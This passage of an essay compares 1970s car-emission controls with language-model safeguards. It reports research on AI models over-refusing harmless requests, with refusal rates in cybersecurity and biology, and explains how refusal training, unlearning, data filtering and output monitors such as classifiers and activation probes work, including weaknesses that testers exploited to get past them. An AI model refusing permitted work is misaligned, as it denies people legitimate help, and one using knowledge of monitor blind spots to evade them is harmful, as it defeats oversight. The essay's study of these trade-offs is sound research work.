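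Industry critics pointed out that California's test was easier than the federal one and that the oxygen sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles. The system also used fuel injection, which cost about $150 more than a carburettor, and Volvo had demonstrated it only on a four-cylinder engine. Its catalyst contained about one part rhodium to five parts platinum, but South African mines produced only about one part rhodium to 19 parts platinum. These were fair objections to fitting the system to every American car at once, but they didn't undermine the emissions result. By 1978 Ford and General Motors were selling some four-cylinder cars in California with three-way catalysts and electronically controlled carburettors instead of fuel injection.

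The Volvo test did not show that exhaust could be cleaned without any loss of fuel economy, because the researchers compared the car with other Volvos that had emission controls, not with one tuned purely for economy. The catalyst also required the engine to run at 14.5 parts of air per part of fuel. A leaner engine can use less fuel, and most of Fleming and Campbell's best-economy settings were leaner than the manufacturers' own. General Motors claimed only that, with its first three-way system, a California Pontiac Sunbird would now match the fuel economy of Sunbirds sold elsewhere, which met looser limits.

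The success of the device also affected the limits. When California published the Volvo results, Congress was considering whether to delay the strict nitrogen oxide limit until 1985 or even drop it. Dexter thinks the results probably helped keep federal limits strict. In 1977 Congress settled on one gram per mile from the 1981 model year, which was looser than the original target of 0.4 grams but half the limit then in force. General Motors planned to fit three-way catalysts to all its cars for that model year. So some of the benefit of the better device went into cleaner air rather than more freedom in tuning the engine.

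### The deadline and the court case

Carmakers had rejected catalytic converters in 1964, when California certified them as practical. The main change after that was the Clean Air Act of 1970, which set a deadline for emissions cuts that engine adjustments could not achieve. The Act also let the EPA postpone the 1975 limits for one year if manufacturers had tried in good faith to meet them and the technology was still not available.

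Volvo asked for a postponement in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors soon followed. Ruckelshaus refused them all in May. The four American companies then took him to court.

The dispute turned on a prediction. The EPA had data from about 500 test cars, but only one had met the 1975 targets and none had done so over the required 50,000 miles. The agency therefore estimated how each company's best systems would perform after that distance:

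emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

For Ford's hydrocarbons, the EPA used a factor of 0.80, which implied that the cars would become cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5. Under the EPA's factor, a car that emitted 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 grams per mile at 50,000 miles, below the target of 0.41, whereas under the Academy's it would emit 0.75.

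In February 1973 the court sent the decision back to the EPA. Leventhal accepted that the agency could rely on predictions, but required it to show that its method was reliable. He also reasoned that an unnecessary one-year delay would do relatively little harm to the air, since the 1974 cars were already much cleaner than uncontrolled ones. Refusing a delay that turned out to be necessary could disrupt an industry on which about one American job in seven depended. It might also force the EPA to relax the limits at the last minute, penalising whichever company had spent the most to meet them.

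Ruckelshaus held new hearings and made more cautious estimates. He was now confident that General Motors could meet the original targets with at least 93% of its sales, Ford with 55%, American Motors with 26% and Chrysler with none. In April 1973 he granted the delay. He expected the limits he set for California, about a tenth of the national market, to require converters on every ordinary new car. He thought most models could meet the limits he set for the rest of the country without converters.

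Ruckelshaus's main reason was the risk of manufacturing problems, since nobody had mass-produced these catalysts for cars before. Carmakers had an interest in exaggerating that risk. But he gave weight to evidence from two of their suppliers, Walker Manufacturing and W. R. Grace, because they also expected difficulties even though they would profit from a faster introduction.

He was less impressed by Chrysler, which had spent between a sixth and a tenth as much on emission control as Ford or General Motors. Even relative to sales, its spending was only about a third of theirs. Engelhard accused Chrysler of dropping it as a supplier for telling the EPA that converters would work. Chrysler denied this and said its reasons were economic. It continued to argue that converters would raise costs without improving fuel economy or reducing pollution.

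### Fuel savings, General Motors and the oil crisis

After the court case, Ruckelshaus expected most 1975 models sold outside California to meet the limits without a converter. General Motors still fitted one to every 1975 car, including small cars that could have passed without it. The deadline had led the company to develop converters, but it cannot fully explain why the company used them so widely.

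Fuel economy explains much of the rest. General Motors told Congress that the converter would save enough fuel to offset its $150 price by letting engines run at more efficient settings. Dexter cites a *Business Week* report that General Motors planned to fit converters to some 1975 cars even if Congress froze the limits at their 1974 level. In *Fuel Economy Trends and Catalytic Devices* (August 1974), Stempel and Martens set out the basis for the company's decision and called converters "the best compromise" for the mid-1970s. The company also wanted a return on its investment, which one observer put at around $215 million.

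Carmakers had already made their main commitments to converters when the oil crisis began in October 1973, with Arab producers cutting off oil exports to the United States. Ruckelshaus had reported in April that the carmakers had ordered the plant and tooling needed to fit converters to all their 1975 cars. But higher fuel prices made converters more attractive. For a car that travels 10,000 miles a year at 12 miles per gallon, a 28% improvement in fuel economy cuts yearly fuel use from 833 gallons to 651. At about 39 cents a gallon, roughly the price before the crisis, the driver saves $71 a year and recovers the $150 cost in a little over two years. At 55 cents, roughly the price afterwards, the driver saves $100 a year and recovers the cost in 18 months.

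The crisis may therefore have encouraged General Motors to extend converters to its whole range. Austin and Hellman cite a May 1974 newspaper report of that decision. At the EPA hearings in March 1973, the company had promised only that fuel economy would not get worse and might improve slightly.

Chrysler seems to have used converters only because it had to meet the emission limits. It doubted that they would save fuel, tried to develop engines that could do without them, and fitted them to the cars that needed them to pass. Converters thus spread partly because the law required lower emissions and partly because one large manufacturer found them a cheaper way to comply. The events of 1964 suggest that fuel savings alone would not have been enough. Carmakers could have used converters then to avoid detuning, but the limits were loose, petrol was cheap and almost all of it contained lead.

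### Honda's cleaner engine

Honda met the original 1975 targets without detuning a conventional engine or fitting a converter. It changed how the fuel burned. Its CVCC engine, short for Compound Vortex Controlled Combustion, had a small extra chamber around each spark plug. Abernathy and Ronan (1980), in *Honda Motor Company's CVCC Engine*, describe how it worked:

1. The carburettor sent a very rich mixture, about four parts of air to one of fuel, into the small chamber, and a lean mixture of about 20 to one into the main cylinder.
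2. The spark easily lit the rich mixture, which made up about 5% of the total.
3. Flame from the small chamber then ignited the lean mixture, which would have been hard to light with a spark alone.

The lean mixture burned slowly and at a moderate peak temperature, which produced less nitrogen oxide. It also stayed warm for longer, giving hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide time to burn. Early versions still emitted too many hydrocarbons. According to Honda's *Introducing the CVCC*, engineers solved this by redesigning the exhaust manifold so that the heat of the gas burned off more of what remained. The engine therefore relied on some burning in the exhaust, without a catalyst.

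In December 1972 the EPA tested three cars with Honda's engine, one of which had completed 50,000 miles, and they became the first to meet the 1975 targets. Honda did not yet make a car large enough for the engine, so it used Nissan Sunny bodies. It also converted two larger Chevrolets. Abernathy and Ronan report that tests by the EPA, Honda and others answered Detroit carmakers' objections that the design would waste fuel, lack power and fail on large V8 engines.

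The National Academy of Sciences estimated that controlling emissions with an engine like Honda's would cost about $70 a year, less than a third of its estimate for a converter system. It worried that once American companies had invested in converters, they would keep making them for years even if a better engine was available. Ruckelshaus agreed that Honda's system seemed superior, but concluded that other manufacturers would need well over five years to change their factories. Ford and Chrysler said a complete change would take a decade. They could bolt a converter to the engines they already made, and this mattered more than which technology was better in principle.

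Honda had chosen its approach partly because it doubted that converters would keep working in ordinary use. As a small, recent entrant to the car market, it also needed something its larger rivals lacked. The engine sold well, and cars with it had the EPA's highest fuel economy ratings from 1974 to 1977, although they were also small and light.

Stricter nitrogen oxide limits later weakened the case for engines like Honda's. Dexter judged that neither Honda's engine nor Chrysler's lean-burn engine could meet the strictest limits without added devices that might spoil their performance. Chrysler cut its planned 1976 production of lean-burn cars from 200,000 to 65,000. But a repair-shop owner writing in The Truth About Cars (2012) recalled that no Honda sold in America needed a converter until 1980.

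Honda's success shows that manufacturers could respond to poor fuel economy by improving combustion so that it produced less pollution, instead of treating the exhaust afterward. The equivalent for a language model would be refusal training that separates harmful requests from harmless ones so accurately that the developer gains little by loosening it.

### Diesel trucks under the 2010 limits

International Harvester, whose name is on the 1973 case, became Navistar in 1986. It kept making trucks and later faced the same choice between controlling pollution in the engine and treating the exhaust. From 2010, US rules limited nitrogen oxides from new heavy diesel engines to 0.2 grams per horsepower-hour. A three-way catalyst can't meet such a limit because diesel engines run with excess air, so their exhaust is always outside the narrow window the catalyst needs.

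Navistar's main rivals, including Cummins, Daimler and Volvo, used selective catalytic reduction. This system sprays urea solution into the exhaust, where heat turns the urea into ammonia. On a catalyst, the ammonia converts nitrogen oxides to nitrogen and water even when oxygen is present. Navistar instead recirculated more exhaust through the engine, so truck owners did not have to buy urea and refill a second tank.

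Navistar's large truck engines didn't meet the limit, but the company kept selling them by using credits it had earned from engines that were cleaner than earlier rules required. By 2012 those credits were running out. The EPA issued a temporary rule that let Navistar pay penalties instead, but its rivals sued, and a federal appeals court struck the rule down in June. In July, Navistar announced it would add urea-based exhaust treatment.

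In some ways this is a better test than the events of 1975, because the competing companies faced the same limit in the same years and had similar customers. But only one company failed, and its engines also had reliability problems, so poor engineering may have contributed. The winners still controlled some pollution inside the engine. Most recirculated some exhaust, but the catalyst let them recirculate less and tune their engines to burn less fuel.

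## Restrictions built into a model, and what they cost

Detuning an engine raised its fuel use on every trip, so researchers could measure the loss in miles per gallon. Restricting a language model has more varied drawbacks. The model may become worse at mathematics, refuse harmless requests, or lack knowledge that some users need for legitimate work.

### Refusal training and lost ability

In refusal training, a developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and adjusts the model's weights until it tends to refuse such requests. Many developers follow this with reinforcement learning. The model should then decline harmful requests it has never seen and otherwise work as before, but changing its weights can also affect its answers to other requests.

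OpenAI reported this kind of side effect in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human ratings to follow instructions. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including translation and reading comprehension. This loss is called the alignment tax, an idea that *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing some pre-training text into the later training. The training also aimed to make the model more helpful, so refusals can't explain the whole loss.

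Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, isolated the effect of safety training on s1.1-32B, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. They trained two versions of it further on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, going through the set five times. One version learned from refusals that followed a short, fixed line of thought, and the other from refusals that followed a long chain of reasoning. They then gave each version three tests of difficult mathematics and science, along with 1,000 new harmful questions, and used another model to judge whether the answers to the harmful questions were harmful.

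| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With short refusals added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With reasoned refusals added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but they lowered accuracy to below its level before reasoning training. Reasoned refusals reduced accuracy by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers to three questions in ten. In a third model, LIMO32B, reasoned refusals reduced accuracy on the science test by eight points without reducing harmful answers.

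These losses probably overstate what a careful developer would face. A model trained on the same brief line of thought 5,000 times may learn to think briefly about everything. Huang and colleagues also trained only on safety examples, whereas OpenAI had mixed in other material. They describe their procedure as a simplified version of how companies make reasoning models.

Other researchers have since tried to reduce the loss. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the fall in reasoning performance from the original weights θ₀ to the new weights θ:

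tax = J(θ₀) − J(θ), if this is positive

Measured by J, the model's score on reasoning tasks, the tax in the table is 30.9 points for short refusals and 7.1 for reasoned ones. SAVeR² is designed to avoid this tax by training on moderately difficult examples and rewarding answers that a program can check. Another method freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning and trains the rest to produce refusals. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier remedies had reduced the tax but left a slight loss.

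### How often models refuse harmless requests

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, measured over-refusal before and after safety training in three small open-weight models. They compared three methods:

- **Imitation:** the model learns to copy example answers.
- **Imitation with reasoning:** the examples also explain why a request is safe or harmful.
- **Preference training:** the model sees a better and a worse answer to the same request and learns to favour the better one.

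They then tried 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a test made up of questions that sound dangerous but aren't. The models refused the following shares:

| Model | Before | Imitation | Imitation with reasoning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

Safety training increased over-refusal in every case, but by very different amounts. Gemma trained with reasoning over-refused the least and looks almost free of the problem, yet 38.6% of a large set of jailbreaks still got harmful answers from it. For Gemma with preference training, that figure was only 3.4%, but the model refused almost a third of the harmless prompts.

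XSTest's prompts are designed to provoke mistakes, so its results don't show how often ordinary users run into them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 real prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt had a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers that avoided useful detail as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a computer harder to break into) and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, but no requests about reading system logs.

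The models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. They refused 21.8% of prompts in which students explained that they had permission, compared with 11.6% of prompts without that explanation. When the researchers removed the explanation from those prompts, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Attackers often claim to have permission too, which may be why the explanation raised refusals. The three models in the study date from 2024, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

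*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested how models on sale in May 2026 responded to requests for help with protein design. It used 47 sets of three prompts that described the same task but named different proteins. The first was an ordinary human protein, the second came from a dangerous organism, and the third was a toxin or came from a tightly regulated organism. Across 19 models, 20.0% of responses to the ordinary prompts were refusals.

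Refusal rates varied widely around that average. On the ordinary prompts, Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 76.6% and GPT-5.5 57.9%, while most of the others refused less than 7% of the time. Some of the models with low rates refused almost nothing, however harmful. But a model can be strict about harmful requests without refusing a large share of harmless ones. Grok 4.20 refused every time on a separate set of 15 clearly harmful prompts, but only 3.0% of the time on the ordinary ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close, at 96% and 3.8%.

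These figures can't all be attributed to restrictions built into the models, because Weidener and colleagues tested each company's whole service, including any filters around the model. Filters blocked every clearly harmful prompt that Anthropic's models were recorded as refusing. On the main prompts, 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals gave the same type of reason, which also suggests a filter with standard replies. Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless prompts more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, but a change in its filters could explain this as well as a change in its training could.

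Refusals are much rarer in everyday use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 100,000 prompts sent to a public chatbot. The models refused 2.3% to 4.3% of them, and some of those refusals were probably correct, since some prompts may have been harmful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also found that the model itself rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. But in Anthropic's coding tests related to cybersecurity, Claude Sonnet 5 refused more harmless requests than Sonnet 4.6, although it also refused malicious ones much more reliably.

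None of these rates would capture a restriction that makes a model's answers worse without making it refuse. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) highlighted such limits on AI-development requests.

### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

As a model processes a request, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat this list as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions, where requests the model handles similarly tend to be close together. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) uses these positions to compare correct and mistaken refusals in Llama-3.1-8B.

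They took the average position of harmful requests that the model refused and subtracted the average position of harmless requests that it answered. The result is a direction, r, that points towards refusal. They then removed that direction from the activations, h, while the model was running:

h′ = h − (h · r)r

Here r has length one, and h · r measures how far the activations extend in that direction. After the change, the model refused 20% of harmful requests, down from 68%. One direction therefore accounted for most correct refusals, whatever the task.

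Mistaken refusals showed a different pattern. The researchers gave the model harmless tasks involving unpleasant text, such as translating an alarming sentence or judging its emotional tone. The requests it wrongly refused lay among ordinary requests for the same task, not near the harmful ones. The direction from answered to refused requests also varied by task, and its average similarity to the direction for harmful requests was 0.41, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

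This makes over-refusal hard to correct. When the researchers weakened refusal in general, the model lost more of its correct refusals than its mistaken ones. Making a separate adjustment for each task eliminated the mistaken refusals and kept more of the correct ones. That is promising, but the result comes from one small model and a handful of tasks, and a developer can't list in advance everything users will ask for.

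Campbell and colleagues also studied what triggers refusals by training a simple program to predict them from a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning. Given a refused prompt and an answered one, the program assigned the refused one a higher refusal risk 83% of the time. A program that used only the presence of attack-related words or a claim of permission managed 57%, little better than guessing. The models were evidently responding to resemblance in meaning, not just to particular words, so refusals spread most easily in dual-use fields.

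### Training a model to judge its answer

OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by changing what its training rewards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method, which the company used for GPT-5. OpenAI's earlier refusal training had taught models to decide from the request whether to help. As a result, o3 gave full instructions for setting off a firework material from a distance when the request looked like an engineering exercise, but refused when the user asked for the same information slightly more bluntly.

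The new method teaches the model to consider whether its answer would be safe:

1. The model first learns from examples that follow a written safety policy. Depending on the request, they answer fully, give only general guidance, or decline and suggest alternatives.
2. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out its own answers. One grader scores each answer's safety, s, from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness, h, from 0 to 1.
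3. The reward is the product of the two scores:

reward = h × s

For example, a detailed but dangerous answer might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. General guidance that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The reward therefore favors the most useful answer that is still safe.

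OpenAI tested the method by training two models that differed only in their safety training. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the model trained with the new method was as safe as the one trained to refuse, and its safe answers scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers also compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe and 87% of the other's, and judged the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

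The new models' unsafe answers also tended to be less dangerous. In the biology tests, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5's reasoning version. But the two models differed in many other ways, so the training method may not explain the whole improvement.

Like Honda's redesigned engine, safe-completions improve the internal process instead of adding a device afterwards. However, OpenAI was testing its own method and did not report whether it reduced the loss of reasoning ability that Huang and colleagues had found. A legitimate specialist who needs the dangerous details will also still get only general guidance. Other developers may take the same approach, since *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives.

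### Removing knowledge after training

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, where a jailbreak may still reach it. In unlearning, the developer tries to remove that knowledge by training the finished model on two sets of text, one covering what it should forget and the other what it should keep.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested a technique called circuit breaking. When the model reads text about potentially dangerous biology, the training pushes its activations at right angles to their original direction, so that the model can no longer use the information. The training also keeps the activations for harmless text as they were. The technique reduced the model's scores on questions about potentially dangerous biology and had only minor effects on its general knowledge.

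Other forms of unlearning do more damage. O'Brien and colleagues did not test one rival technique, partly because earlier studies had found that it made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

Unlearning also tends to be shallow. Further training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology quickly restored the knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed. This is a serious weakness in an open-weight model, which anyone can train further. It matters less when the developer keeps the weights private and controls any further training, but the result still suggests that unlearning suppresses knowledge more than it removes it.

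### Leaving knowledge out of the training text

Filtering avoids that weakness by removing dangerous material before pre-training begins. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on the same collection of text with and without filtering. Their full filter had two stages:

1. A keyword search passed any document with fewer than two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. This cleared more than 90% of documents at very little cost.
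2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those that it judged dangerous.

The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model. A stricter filter, which removed everything the keyword search flagged, discarded 9.4% of documents in the last stage of training. The full filter discarded 5.0%, so the classifier cleared almost half of the flagged documents. Discarding those documents would be like a model refusing harmless requests.

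The filtered models did no worse on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 subjects outside biology. On the harder version of the dangerous-biology test, which stopped the models from comparing the possible answers, they did no better than guessing. Filtering also withstood further training for far longer than earlier safeguards, which had typically failed within a few hundred steps. After the researchers trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) of the kind of material that had been filtered out, the models still did worse than an unfiltered one.

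Filtering had few apparent drawbacks in these tests, but the models were much less capable than commercial ones. The researchers stopped training the unfiltered model once it could answer about half of the questions on a four-option biology test. They did not train any of the models to hold a conversation, and they tested knowledge only with multiple-choice questions. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from related material, or its performance might suffer more from losing the text. The tests also did not measure how much less useful a filtered model would be to a vaccine researcher, the kind of user most likely to need what the filter removed.

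Filtering also can't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it. When the researchers put a relevant scientific summary in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. A model that can search the web could find such material itself. Circuit breaking did stop models from using information supplied in the prompt, so the two methods worked better together.

Filtering seems to suit factual knowledge better than behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic and generally harmful text from training data and found the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model may need to have seen bad behaviour to avoid it, whereas it can't reproduce technical facts it never learned.

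### Which costs create pressure for an alternative

The loss of reasoning ability is the nearest equivalent to a detuned engine's wasted fuel, because it can affect every difficult question. It is also the drawback that developers seem best able to reduce by improving their training, which gives them a reason to try that before turning to output-side monitors.

Over-refusal creates stronger pressure, but mainly in cybersecurity and biology. A few unnecessary refusals per 100 everyday requests are an annoyance, and users can often rephrase the question. An AI agent that carries out a long task without supervision may simply stop. If a model refuses a share p of harmless requests, and a task needs n of them, the chance of finishing without a refusal is

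(1 − p)ⁿ

A task that needs five requests answered has an 86% chance of finishing if the refusal rate is 3%, but only a 52% chance at the 12.2% that Campbell and colleagues measured. These percentages hold only if refusals are independent. In practice refusals cluster by topic, so some tasks would run smoothly and others would fail almost every time. A security company whose tasks keep failing has good reason to choose another model, which gives the developer good reason to want a more selective restriction.

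Unlearning creates a different kind of pressure because its main problem is that it is unreliable. A developer would therefore want to use a monitor alongside unlearning rather than in place of it.

Filtering costs little to run but is hard to reverse. If a developer removes too much, it has to train the model on the missing material, perhaps from the beginning. It also can't sell the full knowledge to a trusted laboratory while withholding it from everyone else, because all its customers use the same weights. As a partial solution, O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the dangerous material in a separate database that only trusted users' models can search. A monitor is simpler, since the developer can train a single model on everything and relax the monitor for customers it has vetted. The pressure on developers to replace filtering therefore depends less on any measured loss of ability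 than on how much those customers are worth to them.

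## How output-side monitors work, and what they cost

The main drawbacks of a monitor are the computing power it needs and the harmless answers it blocks by mistake. Anthropic has published figures on both for two generations of a monitor it calls Constitutional Classifiers. It built them mainly to stop people from using Claude models to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

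### From written rules to a verdict

The first generation, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), began with a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that lists topics to block and topics to allow. In the version for chemical weapons, the blocked topics include buying and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed topics include household products, school laboratory work and the reactions in catalytic converters.

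The researchers turned these rules into a classifier in five steps:

1. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote requests on the listed topics and answered them.
2. Another model removed any examples in which the first had refused.
3. The researchers multiplied the examples by translating, rewording and disguising them, so that the classifier would recognise the same content in many forms.
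4. They added harmless requests collected from contractors.
5. They trained two copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, on the result. One learned to judge requests and the other to judge answers.

Because a model writes the examples, the developer can change what the monitor blocks by editing the rules and repeating the process. Examples based on the list of allowed topics improved the classifiers' resistance to jailbreaks by more than 40%, probably because they showed more precisely where allowed content ends and blocked content begins.

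Suppose a student asks how a catalytic converter removes carbon monoxide. The first classifier reads the question and produces a score, which estimates how likely it is that the request is harmful. If the score is above a set threshold, the system refuses before the model has written anything. Otherwise the model starts to answer, and the second classifier updates its own score after every token. Each score estimates whether the whole answer will be harmful, judging by the part written so far. If sₜ is the score after t tokens and τ is the threshold, the system stops the answer at the first token where

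sₜ > τ

The student's answer should stay well below the threshold and appear exactly as the model wrote it. If the answer crossed the threshold, the system would cut it off or, in some of Anthropic's later products, use a fallback.

When a monitor scores the answer as it appears, users don't have to wait for a check on the finished text, but harmful text may reach the screen before the score rises. When Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the system stopped too late in 1.17% of cases. A single high score also ends the answer for good, so a long harmless answer has more chances to set off the monitor than a short one.

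### Thresholds and the safety margin

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also flags more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues first decided how many false positives they would accept, then searched for the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. One limit was that the monitor could raise the refusal rate by no more than half a percentage point in longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT. A monitor's false-positive rate is therefore partly its developer's choice. An earlier prototype, in which the researchers had put resistance to jailbreaks first, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

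Some monitors produce only a few distinct scores, which allows less choice of false-positive rate. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that if, say, 2% of harmless exchanges receive the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least that 2%.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's cybersecurity classifiers have a safety margin, so they let through only requests that look clearly safe. The classifiers therefore catch a harmful request even if they score it somewhat too low. The margin also helps if a jailbreak gets slightly past the boundary, because the jailbreak is likely to unlock the harmless material in the margin.

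Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, and the margin falls mostly on the third:

| Group | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual-use | Breaking into a client's network to test its defences | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual-use | Finding software flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
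| Benign | Fixing bugs or analysing system logs | Allow, though the margin catches some |

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2026. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the cybersecurity safeguards on its flagship model blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that this would inconvenience harmless users and let them retry blocked requests on a less capable model.

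A wide margin can catch harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered Claude Fable 5's fallback the day after the model went on sale.

Developers can also reduce false positives without missing more harm by training a more accurate classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such revision. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research. Retraining can also increase false positives. A classifier that Anthropic trained in June 2026 to block a newly reported jailbreak also flagged more harmless coding requests.

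### Reading the answer together with the request

The first system used one classifier for requests and another for answers, and neither had access to the other's input. Some answers look harmless unless they are read alongside the request, and testers learned to exploit this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which processes the request first and then checks the answer against it as the model writes.

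Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the older design and two in 226,000 attempts against the new one, about half the rate. The new design needed 50% more computing because it used a model the size of Haiku, rather than a smaller one, to read the answers.

Reading the answer can also reduce false positives. A monitor that sees only the request has to treat an alarming request as if the model will answer it harmfully. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, argue that this is the main reason such monitors block so many harmless exchanges, since the model often responds to such requests with a refusal or a warning. Working with models that handle both images and text, they trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer would be unsafe. Their method blocked far fewer harmless exchanges than monitors that judged the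 request, and caught harmful ones about as well.

### Screening cheaply first

To bring the computing back down, Cunningham and colleagues arranged their classifiers in a cascade. A cheap classifier screens every exchange, and a more accurate one examines only those that the first finds suspicious. If the first costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share e of exchanges, then

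average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

In the tested version, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of exchanges to it. If c₂, the cost of running the second classifier on one exchange, is 1, the average cost per exchange is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, less than half the cost of running the second classifier on everything. The first classifier can produce many false positives because users don't notice when an exchange goes to the second. But it must miss very little, since the second classifier doesn't check what the first lets through.

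About three-quarters of that 0.43 pays for the first stage, so the researchers next replaced it with something cheaper still. A linear probe is a simple formula applied to the activations that the main model computes anyway as it works. If hₜ is the list of activations at token t, the probe's score is

pₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues use Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models to illustrate how much computation a probe saves. A probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

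A probe's score can jump at a single harmless word. The researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens during training, so that only a sustained signal would count as harmful. They also gave most weight to the points where the probe was most confident of harm. Otherwise the training would have penalised the probe for scoring the harmless opening of a harmful answer as harmless.

In the finished system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. Averaging helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. In tests on past jailbreak attempts, a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than two separate classifiers did, and the probe and classifier together caught more than either did alone.

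Other developers have turned to probes for similar reasons. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes work on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, warns that checking every exchange with a model as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost. Probes were far cheaper, but those trained on short inputs failed on long ones. OpenAI added classifiers that read activations to the two larger GPT-5.6 models. These classifiers can stop an unsafe answer partway through.

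### How separate the monitor is

A monitor that checks requests can stop most attacks before the model produces any output. Sharma and colleagues tested the parts of their first system on a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break it. With safety training alone, 14% of the attacks succeeded. Adding the request classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

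Probes also make the monitor less external. A separate classifier needs only the text of the request x and the answer y, so the same one can guard several models. A probe also needs the activations h, which come from the main model's weights. In the notation used earlier, the verdict changes from S(x, y | φ) to

S(x, y, h | φ)

Retraining the main model changes its activations, so a probe trained on the old ones may become less accurate. A developer who wanted to loosen refusal training would have to retest the probe, and perhaps retrain it, before relying on it to compensate. The three-way catalyst similarly depended on the engine, because it worked only while the engine kept the air-fuel mixture near the point of balance.

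### Compute and refusals

Sharma and colleagues report that the first system added 23.7% to the computing needed to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They calculated this from a sample of 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges, which averaged 19,323 tokens of input and 607 tokens of answer. They priced those tokens at Anthropic's standard rates, once for the main model and once for the classifiers, and assumed an efficient set-up. About 97% of the monitor's cost came from reading requests, because both classifiers were the same size and the inputs were much longer than the answers.

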